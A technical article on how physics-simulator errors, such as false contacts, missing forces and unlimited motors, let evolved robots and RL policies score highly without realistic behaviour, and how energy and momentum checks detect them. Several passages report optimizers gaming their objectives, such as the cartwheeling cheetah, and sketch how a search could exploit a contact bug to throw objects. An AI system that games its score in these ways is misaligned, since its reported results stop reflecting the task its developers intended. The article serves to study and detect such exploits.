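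Lehman and colleagues report that the researchers patched the simulator by increasing the damping of ground contacts, raising the robots' minimum size and changing the time-step calculation so that cells sank less far into the floor. The extra damping removes energy that the floor has already created, but it also slows robots that hop legitimately. The larger minimum size excludes the bodies that had exploited the rule, and only the new time-step calculation addresses the cause.

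Videos are an unreliable way to tell whether such patches have worked. In one class of gaits in the published study, which Cheney and colleagues call the Jitter, the robot moves forward by bouncing the rear of its body up and down. This can be legitimate, but it looks much like the exploit. Adding up the energy at the floor contacts could distinguish the two.

### The cartwheeling cheetah

The best-known case with a trained controller comes from HalfCheetah, a standard MuJoCo task in which a flat, two-legged model must run as fast as possible. Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, used PETS, a planner that trains neural networks to predict the cheetah's motion, searches their predictions for good actions and carries those actions out in MuJoCo. A second optimizer adjusted the planner's settings, such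 as the learning rate. The reported scores come from MuJoCo, so any exploit was of the physics engine, not the learned model.

With the best settings, the cheetah stopped running and began to cartwheel. The top agents scored about 50,000 over 1,000 actions. The reward is mostly forward speed, so they averaged about 50 metres per second, or 180 kilometres per hour. Some runs were so fast that MuJoCo's numbers overflowed. Lambert, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning*, quote a typical warning of an invalid or huge acceleration 40.42 seconds into a run.

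The two accounts differ slightly on the cause. Zhang and colleagues describe a bug that lets the forward speed grow to infinity, in which case the engine creates the energy. Lambert and colleagues say that successive cartwheels built up speed until the simulator failed, so the motors may have supplied most of the energy before that point. An energy balance would have shown which account is right.

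High speed alone does not show that the simulator created energy. At 50 metres per second, the 14-kilogram model has 17,500 joules of kinetic energy, which motors averaging 350 watts could supply over a full 50-second run. The simulated motors have no top speed, so they can deliver full torque however fast the joints turn. Real motors could not do this, but it would not violate conservation of energy.

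The time step, however, makes spurious energy likely. HalfCheetah's physics step is 10 milliseconds, and a cheetah at this speed travels half a metre in that time. If it rolls like a wheel with a radius of half a metre, it turns 57 degrees per step, so a limb can go from above the floor to deep inside it before the contact solver acts. The energy total for each floor contact would show when the floor began to add energy, perhaps many seconds before the overflow. The check would have fired no later than the step that produced the warning.

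Zhang and colleagues did not patch the engine, and they stopped plotting the training curves once a third of the agents had crashed. One of their tuning methods avoided the cartwheels by accident. It returned agents to an earlier checkpoint when their scores fell sharply, which discarded agents that had begun to stumble, the first stage in learning to roll. Nearly all of its agents learned to run fast instead, with scores of around 10,000. Lambert later discussed the cartwheels as simulator exploitation in Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, and DeepMind added them to its list of cases where AI systems satisfy a task's wording but not its purpose.

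### Missing forces and flying robots

Numeric overflow can also hide a large force. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved controllers for the cable that stops an aircraft landing on a carrier. The score rewarded smooth braking with low forces on the aircraft and pilot. Lehman and colleagues report that nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, which made Feldt suspicious. The controllers produced forces so large that their stored values overflowed to zero, and the program scored them as zero stress.

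Whether a momentum check would have caught the error depends on how the program used that zero. Stopping a 10-tonne aircraft from 60 metres per second takes an impulse of 600,000 newton-seconds. If the simulated aircraft slowed down while the log showed no force, the check would have flagged the first overflow. But if the program also used the false zero to move the aircraft, the aircraft would have kept its speed during those steps and the check would have passed.

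Lehman and colleagues also describe robots in the video game NERO that evolved a wiggle that let them walk up vertical walls because of a bug in the Torque game engine. After the developers fixed the bug, the robots went back to walking around walls. To climb steadily, a robot needs an average upward force equal to its weight, and on a vertical wall only friction or a grip can provide it. If the log showed neither, the vertical momentum balance would have failed soon after the feet left the ground. But game engines often move characters directly without computing forces, and the engineer would then have to calculate the missing force from the motion.

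University of Tsukuba's *EC surprising us again* (2026) describes the most recent case, from March 2026, in which a student used a genetic algorithm to evolve soft virtual robots for a simple task. The best score rose over the generations and then levelled off, as it does in a successful run. The supervisor knew the task was difficult and asked for a video, which showed the robot flying away. The post doesn't identify the simulator or the bug, or mention a patch.

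Even so, a check on this robot would need only the masses and positions of its parts. If the simulator has no air, the robot's centre of mass must accelerate downward at g from the moment it leaves the ground, however the robot moves. A 1-kilogram robot that hovers for one second has received 9.8 newton-seconds of unexplained upward impulse, and the check would detect the error within the first few simulation steps of flight. If the robot instead rose and fell like a thrown ball, its flight would pass the check. The error would then be in the launch, and finding it would require the contact forces and the work done by the robot's muscles.

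## Contact errors that throw objects in robot benchmarks

The stories above come without logs, so an engineer can only guess how much energy each simulator created. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) recorded such logs in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*. Their tool, SimuGuard, attaches to five published robot benchmarks, which are fixed sets of simulated tasks such as putting a can into a basket. A benchmark's score is the share of attempts (episodes) that succeed. While a trained policy works on a task, SimuGuard saves the state, the motor commands and the contacts at every physics step.

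Most of the results concern two policies on RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots that runs on PhysX. LingBot-VA predicts future video together with its actions, and HyVLA maps camera images and a written instruction to actions.

### A contact that does not exist

In one episode, LingBot-VA puts a can into a basket and lets go. The can drifts at 0.2 metres per second. One 4-millisecond physics step later, it moves at 22 metres per second, although no part of the robot is touching it. The can flies out of the basket and the benchmark records a failure. As Zhou and colleagues note, the camera takes no picture during that step, so someone watching the recording sees the can in flight but can't tell why.

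At that step PhysX reported that the can was 27.5 millimetres deep in the basket wall, but the two pieces were actually 21 millimetres apart. Across 99 such events on this task, the median reported overlap was 21.5 millimetres, and the can moved less than 1 millimetre in the step when the overlap appeared.

Zhou and colleagues traced the false contact to one constant. PhysX builds the can from 22 convex pieces and the basket from 54. To find the distance between two pieces it uses the Gilbert–Johnson–Keerthi algorithm, which closes in on the nearest points with the help of line segments and triangles. A triangle that is almost a line causes numerical trouble, so the program discards it. PhysX 5.3.1, the version in RoboTwin, discards a triangle with corners a, b and c when

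|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³,

with lengths in metres. The cross product has twice the triangle's area as its length, so the test also rejects triangles that are merely small. A right triangle with two sides of 1.8 centimetres gives 1.05 × 10⁻⁷, just under the limit of 1.19 × 10⁻⁷, although it is not thin at all.

Small pieces of a thin wall produce such triangles. When the program discards a good one, the search can stop early with the wrong nearest points. The engine may then choose a face on the far side of a piece as the contact surface and report the gap plus the thickness of the piece as an overlap. PhysX 5.4.0 lowered the limit to 2⁻⁴⁶. Zhou and colleagues ran the collision code outside the simulator on recorded positions, and the old limit reproduced all 20 false contacts they had traced. The new limit removed all 20 and left the depth of four real contacts unchanged.

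### Why momentum balances and energy does not

PhysX removes an overlap within a single step. For the median false contact, this requires a speed of

0.0215 m / 0.004 s ≈ 5.4 m/s,

which a falling object reaches after about 1.5 metres. The measured change in the can's velocity was 4.36 metres per second. The estimate isn't an upper limit, since the can in the first example left about three times as fast as its own overlap would suggest.

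The solver pushes both bodies equally in opposite directions. In RoboTwin the can weighs 10 grams and the basket 500. If both start at rest and separate at 5.4 metres per second, the can leaves at 5.3 and the basket recoils at 0.1. Each has 0.053 newton-seconds of momentum, in opposite directions, so the total is still zero. (If friction with the table holds the basket back, the log shows the table's force and the balance still closes.)

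The kinetic energies add instead of cancelling. For masses m₁ and m₂ at rest, a reported overlap d and a time step h, the energy created is about

½ · m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂) · (d/h)²,

which is positive whatever the masses. Here it is 0.14 joules, nearly all of it in the can. In the same step, gravity could supply less than a ten-thousandth of a joule to a can drifting at 0.2 metres per second. Two bodies squeezed together might have stored some elastic energy, but these two never touched.

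An energy balance for the whole robot could easily miss 0.14 joules. If the arms' motors do 10 joules of work and the tolerance is 5% of that, the check allows an error of half a joule. However, the running total for the contact between the can and the basket turns positive at the first step of the false contact.

A smaller time step makes this error worse, as with the earlier robot sunk into the floor, because the depth of the false contact depends on the gap and the wall's thickness, not the time step. If PhysX still removed the 21.5 millimetre overlap in one step, a step of 1 millisecond would require a speed of 21.5 metres per second and create 16 times as much energy.

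### How fast each engine removes an overlap

NVIDIA, which makes PhysX, knows about the violent separation, though perhaps not the false contact. Its *Best Practices Guide* has an entry titled "Overlapping objects explode", which warns that the engine tries to resolve overlaps in one time step and recommends limiting the separation speed. It also suggests more velocity iterations (repeated passes of the solver), because these reduce the energy "injected" to separate the objects.

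Zhou and colleagues tested such remedies without a robot. They placed the can at rest in the basket at 300 random poses and let each engine push it out. In 288 of these poses, the real overlap was at least 5 millimetres. They counted the can as thrown if it reached 1 metre per second and travelled 4 centimetres. The last column below follows from the can's mass and exit speed.

| Engine and setting | Cans thrown | Exit speed | Time to remove the overlap | Kinetic energy |
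|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhysX as in RoboTwin | 91% | 8.77 m/s | 2.6 ms | 385 mJ |
| PhysX, can of 100 g instead of 10 g | 90% | 6.86 m/s | 3.3 ms | 2,350 mJ |
| PhysX, more solver iterations | 90% | 16.78 m/s | 1.4 ms | 1,410 mJ |
| PhysX, separation limited to 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 m/s | 16.5 ms | 9 mJ |
| PhysX, separation limited to 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 m/s | 169 ms | 0.1 mJ |
| MuJoCo, default | 5% | 0.56 m/s | 38.6 ms | 1.6 mJ |
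| MuJoCo, stiffer contacts | 42% | 1.99 m/s | 10.6 ms | 20 mJ |

MuJoCo removes the overlap over about ten steps, so it gives the can less than a two-hundredth of the energy that PhysX does. This difference depends on the settings as much as on the engine. With stiffer contacts, MuJoCo also throws the can in 42% of the poses. Bullet, a third engine, expels the can from a 20-millimetre overlap at 1 metre per second by default, but at 10 metres per second with stronger error correction.

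More solver iterations nearly doubled the exit speed. The test increased both position and velocity iterations, so it doesn't directly contradict NVIDIA's advice. Making the can heavier reduced its exit speed slightly but gave it six times the energy, because the engine sets a target speed and applies whatever force is needed to reach it. An optimizer that could choose an object's mass would therefore get more spurious energy from a heavier object.

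### Detection by speed

SimuGuard looks for *contact artifacts*, which Zhou and colleagues define as motion that starts at a contact and that neither gravity nor the robot's own contact can explain. Detection has three stages:

1. *Find a sudden start.* The object has touched something in the last 40 milliseconds, moves faster than 0.5 metres per second, and has changed its velocity by at least 0.35 metres per second within one 4-millisecond step. Within 240 milliseconds it must also travel 4 centimetres, and either fly free for 16 milliseconds or stay in violent contact with its container.
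2. *Rule out a fall.* An object that has dropped by a height Δz can reach a speed of √(2gΔz). SimuGuard keeps the event only if the object's peak speed is more than 1.5 times this.
3. *Rule out a push.* If the robot shoves a basket, the bread inside moves too. SimuGuard discards the event if the object moves less than 1.5 times as fast as the fastest body that was touching both it and the robot.

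These stages compare speeds but don't compute work. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so an object moving 1.5 times as fast has 2.25 times the energy. A faulty contact can therefore more than double the energy an object gained in a fall without being flagged.

The comparison can also flag motion that creates no energy. A light ball hit elastically by a much heavier moving body can leave at up to twice that body's speed without breaking any law. In one of the test scenes of Zhou and colleagues, a heavy cube lands on a light one in PhysX, their overlap reaches 32 millimetres, and the light cube flies off at 63 metres per second. SimuGuard flags this scene, but the light cube's energy could have come from the heavy one. A heavy cube arriving at 3.1 metres per second, the top speed in the MuJoCo version, could have supplied that energy if it was about 400 times as heavy as the light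 one. Determining whether the engine created energy here requires an energy balance that includes both masses.

The flags are uncertain, so people reviewed them. Five robotics engineers watched 60 clips from the can task without knowing where they came from. They judged the motion implausible in 37 of the 40 flagged clips, a precision of 92.5%, and in none of the 20 unflagged clips, which Zhou and colleagues had picked to look suspicious. The same thresholds were much less precise on two other benchmarks, RoboLab and RoboDojo. One of the researchers checked 200 flagged episodes from them and estimated that only 26% and 30% of the flags were real, respectively. Many of the false flags on RoboLab came from a rack sliding on a table. The reviewer found one missed error among 200 unflagged episodes.

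Comparing the growth in reported overlap depth with the bodies' motion improved precision on RoboDojo. A real overlap can grow only as fast as the bodies move, so a reported depth that grows faster indicates a false contact. Of 18 flagged episodes in which the depth grew at least 2 millimetres more than the motion allowed, 15 were real errors, while only 8 of the 62 flags on contacts shallower than 3 millimetres were. The comparison needs no masses or forces, and the 21.5-millimetre overlap of a can that had moved less than 1 millimetre would fail it.

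### Replaying an episode with one parameter changed

An ejection may not have changed an episode's outcome, because the policy might have failed anyway. Zhou and colleagues tested for this by repeating recorded episodes with one parameter changed.

The repeated run must match the original exactly until the point where the engineer changes something. Reloading the state just before the ejection doesn't ensure this in PhysX. According to NVIDIA's *Known Physics Limitations*, the engine keeps internal contact data between steps that it cannot save, so a run resumed in mid-contact may come out differently. SimuGuard therefore rebuilds the scene from its random seed and applies the recorded motor commands from the first step. In a check on 96 failed RoboTwin episodes, every recorded number matched across 2.42 million steps. Even a small omission can break the match. In LIBERO, a MuJoCo benchmark,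 the benchmark's code alters the solver's starting guess between steps. All 400 replays matched when this guess was restored, and none of 33 matched when it wasn't.

The change takes effect 0.1 seconds before the first artifact, so any later difference comes from the change alone. On the can task, limiting the separation speed to 1 metre per second turned 18 of 21 failures with an artifact into successes. A heavier can did the same for 14, and more solver iterations for 12. When the researchers instead applied the limit or the heavier can from the first step, the two failures without any artifact also became successes, so those runs gave little evidence about the cause of the failures.

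To correct the scores, the researchers limited only the thrown object, and only for 0.3 seconds around the artifact. As a control, they applied the same limit to 133 episodes without an artifact, and no outcome changed.

The replay is also limited because the robot repeats its recorded commands even if the can is now somewhere else. A policy that could see the can might have recovered or made a new mistake.

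### What the audit found

The artifacts were concentrated in five RoboTwin tasks that involve placing objects in thin-walled containers, such as baskets and bowls. LingBot-VA failed 44 of 260 episodes on these tasks, and 40 of those failures contained an artifact. On the other 45 tasks, 12 of its 146 failures did. HyVLA failed 10 episodes on the five container tasks, and 6 of those failures contained an artifact.

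RoboTwin's scripted demonstration, which uses the exact position of every object, failed in the same way. RoboTwin scores a policy only on starting scenes where this demonstration succeeds. On the can task, RoboTwin had skipped 22 scenes, and the failed demonstration contained an artifact in 16 of them. With the separation limit, the demonstration succeeded in 13 of those 16. The error had therefore affected the choice of scenes before any policy ran.

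The artifacts' effect on LingBot-VA's success rate depends on what would have happened without them. Its reported success rate on the five tasks was 83.1%. Counting all 59 episodes with an artifact as failures gives 75.8%, and counting them all as successes gives 98.5%. In the replays with the brief limit, 21 of the 40 failures became successes and 10 of the 19 successes became failures, for a corrected rate of 87.3%.

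Repairing the engine gives a more direct answer, because the policy can react to its new observations. Zhou and colleagues changed the one constant to its newer value and ran new episodes. LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100, compared with 89 in the released engine, and episodes with an artifact fell from 12 to 0. HyVLA's successes rose from 269 to 290 in 300 episodes. On 39 other tasks, LingBot-VA's result hardly changed, at 719 successes in 780 episodes compared with 721 in the released engine.

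The repair also changed which model looked best. The released engine ranked HyVLA first of five models, although it came fourth on a real robot. The repaired engine's ranking matched the real one, except for a tie for first place. This is weak evidence, because the robot made only 30 attempts per model and several models ranked next to each other differed by one to three successes. On RoboDojo, removing the artifacts did not change the order of the eight models, so contact errors did not explain the gap between simulation and reality there.

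MuJoCo had fewer and slower artifacts, in 2 of 400 LIBERO episodes and 5 of 300 episodes on another benchmark, RoboCasa. But it also produced a false contact in one LIBERO episode, where it calculated that a mug was 243 millimetres deep inside a plate of a microwave oven and pushed the mug with 412 newtons, while its distance function gave 1.4 millimetres.

The audit found two further errors. In one, objects in 650 of LIBERO's 2,000 stored starting states overlap the floor or a table by up to 38 millimetres. MuJoCo pushes them out at up to 1.8 metres per second. They come to rest before the policy acts, so the scores barely change. Checking the first state for overlaps would find this error without running the simulation.

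In RoboLab, some objects stick to an opened gripper or pass through it. A separate rule flagged 179 of 4,800 episodes, and of the 20 flagged episodes the researchers inspected, 10 contained real errors. In one, a drill hangs from a single finger past the edge of the table. If the arm's motors supply the work of lifting the drill and the log includes the finger's force, both energy and momentum balance. The error is in the contact law, because a rigid finger can push and rub but can't pull.

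### What a search could gain from the same error

Zhou and colleagues audited finished policies, which had not been trained to use the false contact and mostly did worse because of it. But 19 of LingBot-VA's successes also contained an artifact, mostly on the can task, where a thrown can sometimes lands back in the basket. When the replay slowed the ejection, 10 of the 19 failed. These 10 resemble exploits because their success depended on how the simulator mishandled a contact. The dependence may be accidental, though, because the robot had acted on the can's new position after the ejection, and its recorded commands no longer fit when the can stayed in place during the replay.

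Further training on the same task would probably teach a policy to avoid the contact error. LingBot-VA succeeded in 51 of 53 can episodes without the error but in only 16 of 37 with it, so placements that don't trigger it tend to score higher. The policy might then learn to keep cans away from thin walls for a reason that doesn't apply to a real robot.

A different score would reverse this. Suppose the task is to get the can into a bin 2.5 metres away as fast as possible. An object launched at 5.4 metres per second and 45 degrees flies 2.9 metres if air resistance is negligible. The arm would only have to set the can down in the right pose, and a contact error in the physics engine would throw it. A search would find this effect quickly, since 41% of LingBot-VA's episodes with the can contained an artifact.

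Aiming the throw would be harder. In the first example, the false contact appeared only because of data that PhysX had stored five steps earlier, so a slightly different approach might not trigger it. A planner that tries exact action sequences in a deterministic simulator could still find a well-aimed throw by luck and repeat it. Real overlaps throw objects more dependably. In the stress test, the median exit speed in PhysX was 0.13 metres per second for overlaps below 10 millimetres and 9.4 for deeper ones. The repaired constant doesn't prevent these throws, and the light cube still leaves at 63 metres per second.

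Researchers train policies in RoboTwin. RLinf's *RL with RoboTwin Benchmark* offers reinforcement learning on 46 RoboTwin tasks, including one of the five container tasks. *SimpleVLA-RL* (2025) reports that such training produced a behaviour, "pushcut", that was absent from the training data. Neither source shows a policy using the false contact.

Evidence that trained policies use other contact errors is mostly anecdotal. *Factory* (2022) says simulation developers commonly see learning agents find and exploit any inaccuracy. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) says grasping policies often do this, typically through unrealistic friction. In *IndustReal* (2023), Tang, Lin and colleagues trained a simulated robot to insert pegs into holes and measured the deepest overlap in each episode. When training ignored every episode with an overlap above 1 millimetre and gave the others less weight the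 deeper their overlap, the policy succeeded in about 85 to 88% of tests. With only one of these rules, or neither, success stayed below 40%. The policy trained with neither rule did badly even when episodes with deep overlaps could count as successes, so the experiment is stronger evidence that overlaps interfere with learning than that policies benefit from them.

An optimizer could also exploit a faulty contact that adds energy too slowly for SimuGuard to detect. The first stage ignores velocity changes below 0.35 metres per second in 4 milliseconds, an acceleration of about nine times gravity, so a faulty contact could push an object at eight times gravity for as long as it lasted. The stage also ignores anything slower than 0.5 metres per second. If a faulty contact made a 1-kilogram box creep up a fixed 30-degree ramp at 0.4 metres per second, the box would gain about 2 joules every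 second. SimuGuard would never flag it, but the energy total for the ramp contact would rise from the first step.

If an overlap persists without moving anything, even the total energy stays constant. Abuelsamen (2026) surveyed 113 learning-based methods for robot hands in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* and found no reported measurements of how deep a fingertip sinks into an object under the load of a grasp. A simulated hand could hold an object for a whole episode with its fingertips several millimetres inside the object, and only a limit on overlap depth would flag the grasp.

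## Exploits that violate no conservation law

A simulator can be badly wrong even when every conserved quantity balances, as with the grasp in which the fingertips stay sunk in the object. An optimizer selects only for score, so it will exploit this kind of error as readily as one that creates energy.

### What a closed balance proves

The reasoning behind an energy or momentum check has four steps:

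1. Every real motion obeys the balance laws.
2. The engineer has the right masses and other constants, and the log contains every flow.
3. This trajectory's residual is larger than numerical error can explain.
4. Therefore the trajectory is not a real motion.

If a trajectory's high score depends on violating a conservation law, the trajectory is an exploit. A trajectory can also obey the conservation laws and still be unrealistic. The simulated drill that hung from a single finger can satisfy both the energy and the momentum balance, but a real drill would fall.

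Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael prove a precise version of this for state constraints. They add up the squared residuals of several constraints, each with a positive weight. A correct prediction always gives a sum of zero, and one violation cannot cancel another because squares are never negative. But a sum of zero does not guarantee a valid step if the set of states that satisfy the constraints has more dimensions than the set of states the system can reach in that step. In that case, there are states arbitrarily close to the correct one that satisfy every constraint even though the system could not have reached them.

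### Errors along a level set

A *level set* contains all the states that share the same values of the conserved quantities. An error that moves the state along its level set changes none of those values, so no check on them can detect it.

Suppose a 1-kilogram puck slides over frictionless ice at 2 metres per second and hits an identical resting puck head-on. In a perfectly elastic collision, the moving puck stops and the other leaves straight ahead at 2 metres per second. Suppose a faulty contact solver instead gives the struck puck 1.5 metres per second forward and 0.5 to the left, gives the other 0.5 forward and 0.5 to the right, and sets both spinning clockwise at 25 radians per second. If the pucks are uniform discs with a radius of 4 centimetres, all the balances close:

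- The forward momentum is still 2 newton-seconds, and the sideways momenta cancel.
- The pucks have 1.5 joules of energy from their motion across the ice and 0.5 from their spin, which adds up to the original 2 joules.
- The clockwise angular momentum of the spins cancels the anticlockwise angular momentum of the pucks moving past each other.

Each puck has two velocity components and a spin rate, so the collision has six unknowns. Conservation of energy, momentum in two directions and angular momentum gives only four equations, so a two-dimensional family of outcomes passes the checks. A search for trick shots around an obstacle could use any of them. The contact law excludes this outcome because the pucks' surfaces were not sliding across each other before the impact, and friction cannot start them sliding. A separate energy total for friction, as described earlier, would show a gain of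 0.75 joules.

The gap is wider for a four-legged robot with twelve joints, which has six velocities for the trunk and one for each joint, or 18 in total. Energy, linear momentum and angular momentum give seven equations, so eleven combinations of velocities remain unchecked.

In general, a state described by n numbers with k independent conserved quantities has an (n − k)-dimensional level set. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael count independent quantities by the rank of the matrix of their gradients, so energy and its square count as one. Acrobot's observation has six numbers and three independent invariants, which leaves three dimensions. Runs at a fixed energy also fill three dimensions, so they call a zero residual locally sufficient in this case. Without the energy invariant, a zero residual is necessary but not sufficient.

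"Sufficient" here means only that some run at that energy could pass through the state, not that the state correctly follows the one before. With the motor off, each Acrobot state has exactly one correct successor, but a simulator could move Acrobot to a different state with the same energy.

### Wrong parameters

A simulator with a wrong mass conserves the energy of a different machine, as in the Acrobot example with a wrong link length. Suppose a model file lists a 20-kilogram robot at 16 kilograms because someone forgot the battery. If the motors do 157 joules of work in a jump and no energy is lost, the simulated robot rises 1 metre and the real one 80 centimetres. An energy audit that reads the mass from the same file will show no discrepancy. If the audit uses the robot's measured mass instead, the simulated rise requires 196 joules, 39 more than the motors supplied.

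If the file gives one material too low a density, a design search will tend to build more of the body from it, which can enlarge the error.

Timing can be wrong in the same way. *GAUGE* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared three physics engines with motion-capture recordings of real objects. In Genesis, a pendulum's period was 2.47 times the real one, but its energy at the end of a longer run was only 4% too high. A pendulum that takes 2.47 times as long as it should to swing through the right arc has about a sixth of the right kinetic energy at the bottom. An energy check at every step would detect this if it used the measured mass and length. A check could miss the error if it used a wrong moment of inertia from the engine, or compared only the first and last energies.

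For simple systems, software can work out which constant a simulator is really using. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael search a simulator's runs for an expression that stays constant, then adjust one constant at a time in the known energy formula (or in a formula for the arm's geometry) until the formula matches that expression. This identified the wrong constant in all seven of their parameter faults. When no single constant could explain a fault, as with the dropped Coriolis term, the method reported that instead of forcing a fit. However, it needs nearly exact data, and for the energy formula, noise of one part in 100,000 made it fail.

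Some parameter errors do not change free motion. If every mass and moment of inertia in a hanging linkage doubles, the linkage swings exactly as before, because the gravitational forces and the inertia both double. The error appears only when a motor with a known torque drives the linkage, or when someone weighs it.

Successful training is not evidence that the parameters are right. In another experiment, Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael sped up learning on Acrobot with an extra reward based on its energy. When they computed the energy with a mass that was wrong by 10%, 30% or 100%, the policies learned about as fast as with the correct mass. Only an error of 300% slowed learning noticeably.

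### Missing forces

If a simulator leaves out a force, the force is missing from both the motion and the log, so the conservation check still passes. Air resistance is a common example. In *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot that ran at 13.2 metres per second on a treadmill and 11.65 outdoors. At 12 metres per second, a robot with a drag area (frontal area times drag coefficient) of 0.3 square metres loses about 310 watts to the air. A simulator without air omits this loss, and an audit of its log cannot detect the omission.

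A robot on a treadmill also avoids most of this drag, because it runs in place and meets no headwind. That may explain part of the difference between the two speeds, although the running surface also changed.

When a simulation leaves out fluid forces, an optimizer gains more if it can also choose the body's shape, because wide fins and large flat feet meet no drag. An engineer can find some missing forces by looking for entries in the log that stay at zero when they shouldn't, such as MuJoCo's field for fluid forces during a sprint. A coasting test on hardware can reveal forces that nobody thought to include. The engineer sets a wheel or joint moving with its motor off, records how quickly it slows down, and compares this with the simulation.

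### Friction that is wrong but still removes energy

A puck that slides across a level floor at speed v stops after a distance

d = v² / (2μg).

A 1-kilogram puck sliding across a floor at 3 metres per second stops after 1.53 metres if the friction coefficient μ is 0.3 and after 0.76 metres if μ is 0.6. Energy balances in both cases, because the puck starts with 4.5 joules and friction removes 2.94 newtons × 1.53 metres = 4.5 joules or 5.89 newtons × 0.76 metres = 4.5 joules. Momentum also balances, because the stronger force acts for half as long. Friction always points against the motion and only removes energy, but at least one of the two distances is wrong for any given puck and floor.

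An optimizer could exploit an error in friction in either direction. Too much friction raises the score if the task is to stop a sliding box before the edge of a table, and too little raises it if the task is to send the box as far as possible.

The friction limit from the contact law, |f_t| ≤ μ f_n, detects a friction coefficient that is set too high but not one that is set too low. Suppose an engineer has measured μ as 0.3 by tilting the surface until the puck slides steadily. If the simulator uses 0.6, the friction on the sliding puck is twice the limit. But if the measured value is 0.6 and the simulator uses 0.3, the friction is within the limit. To detect that error, the check has to use the stronger rule that friction on a sliding body equals μ f_n.

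Abuelsamen describes a way to classify contact models by testing each one against the whole contact law, including its rules on overlap. An engineer can apply the same tests to a trajectory if the engine records the quantities they require. Isaac Lab's contact sensor reports the force, its duration and an average contact point, but not how deeply the bodies overlap.

Detecting other errors requires a law about the direction of time. If the puck's motion ran in reverse, the puck would start at rest, take 4.5 joules of heat from the floor and speed up to 3 metres per second. In an ordinary rigid-body simulator, the energy total for the contact would turn positive and reveal the error. In a simulator that also tracks heat, energy would balance exactly. However, the floor's entropy would fall by 4.5 joules divided by its temperature of 293 kelvin, or about 0.015 joules per kelvin, with no increase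 elsewhere, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. The equilibrium limit on the chemical reactor described earlier comes from the same law.

### Motors without limits

As with the cartwheeling cheetah, the energy balance still holds when a simulated motor delivers full torque at any speed, because the motor's work is counted as energy input. A real motor can't do this, because as it spins it generates a voltage that opposes the battery. The faster it spins, the less voltage remains to drive current through its windings, and the less torque it can produce.

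Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, estimated the motor limits of the four-legged robot Spot. In their model, a knee can apply its full 97 newton-metres only up to 9.5 radians per second, and the available torque falls to zero at 25. If it falls in a straight line between those speeds, the knee can deliver 31 newton-metres at 20 radians per second, or about 630 watts. An idealized motor would still deliver the full 97, or 1,940 watts. The log would record the extra 1,310 watts as motor work, so the energy residual would stay at zero.

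To detect this, the engineer compares every logged pair of torque and speed with the motor's limits, and the total power with what the battery can supply. The comparison is only as good as the motor model. The usual simplified model considers only the voltage v_q that drives the torque-producing current. Tao and colleagues also include a second voltage, v_d, which grows with both speed and current:

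v_d² + v_q² ≤ (γV/√3)²,

where V is the battery voltage and γ = 0.95 is a safety margin. Setting v_d to zero makes the motor look stronger at high speed than it is, so a check based on the simplified model could approve torques that the motor can't produce.

In tests by Tao and colleagues, the real robot ran faster when training included better motor limits. It reached 12.4 metres per second with the full motor model, 11.7 with the simplified one and 11.0 without a speed-dependent limit. They attribute the improvement to preventing "non-physical policy exploitation". The result fits that explanation, but a policy trained on stronger simulated motors can also run badly on weaker real ones without having exploited the extra strength. *Actuator-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Shin, Song and colleagues, 2023) used motor limits in the same way on a 45-kilogram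 robot that ran at 6.5 metres per second.

Miller and colleagues discovered their own motor error in their first hardware trials on Spot, when the measured torques were lower than expected and the legs swung forward too slowly. They then ran the same policy with the same commands on the robot and in simulation, and adjusted the simulated friction and motor limits until joint positions, velocities and actions had similar distributions in both. A policy retrained with the new values ran at over 5.2 metres per second, more than three times the top speed of Spot's standard controller. Comparing distributions works here because the robot and the simulation run the same policy. It would fail as a way to audit an optimized gait against ordinary motion, for the reason given earlier.

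### Correct physics and the wrong score

Sometimes an optimizer exploits a flaw in the score even though the simulator's physics is correct. When Sims first tried to evolve creatures that moved across land, he scored them on their average speed over ten seconds. Lehman and colleagues report that the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid, and fell over. Some added a somersault to travel further. Sims fixed this by giving each creature time to fall before the scoring began.

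Suppose a uniform 10-kilogram tower, 4 metres high, tips over without slipping. Its centre of mass moves 2 metres sideways, so its average speed over ten seconds is 0.2 metres per second. If that speed is the score, a tower twice as tall scores twice as much. The motion is physically possible, so it passes every conservation check. The fall releases about 196 joules of potential energy, which becomes kinetic energy and then heat when the tower lands.

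A tower that falls over instead of walking isn't an exploit by the definition used here, because its score doesn't depend on an error in the simulator. A real tower would fall just as far, so testing it in a second engine or on hardware wouldn't reveal a problem. The individual terms of the energy balance are more informative than the residual because they show that the motors did almost no work and nearly all the energy came from the starting height. An engineer who wants the tower to walk can require the motors to supply the energy.

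Improving the scoring rule may only replace one exploit with another. Lehman and colleagues describe a later project in which Peter Krcah evolved creatures to jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into motionless towers. He then scored them by the height reached by the block that had started lowest. Some evolved into long poles with a heavy head, and they kicked their foot off the ground and turned upside down as they fell. Their scores were nearly ten times higher than before, although they never jumped.

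### Simulators compared with real impacts

Errors in friction and bounce are easiest to find by comparing a simulator with real collisions. In *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021) used 550 recorded tosses of a 10-centimetre acrylic cube onto a wooden table. They adjusted the friction, stiffness and damping of three engines to match the recordings as closely as possible. A tilt test had given a friction coefficient of 0.18, but each engine matched the recordings best with a different value. The last column of the table below applies the sliding-puck formula to these values.

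| Engine | Best-fitting friction | Average position error | Sliding distance from 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 0.10 | 13.5% of the cube's width | 4.59 m |
| MuJoCo | 0.22 | 25.1% | 2.09 m |
| Bullet | 0.36 | 14.9% | 1.27 m |

With the measured coefficient, the puck would slide 2.55 metres. Acosta and colleagues suggest that each engine may need its own coefficient to make up for effects that its contact model leaves out. A coefficient that works for tumbling cubes can therefore be wrong for a sliding puck. If an optimizer turns a tumbling motion into a sliding one, the engine's earlier agreement with recordings is little evidence that the new motion is accurate.

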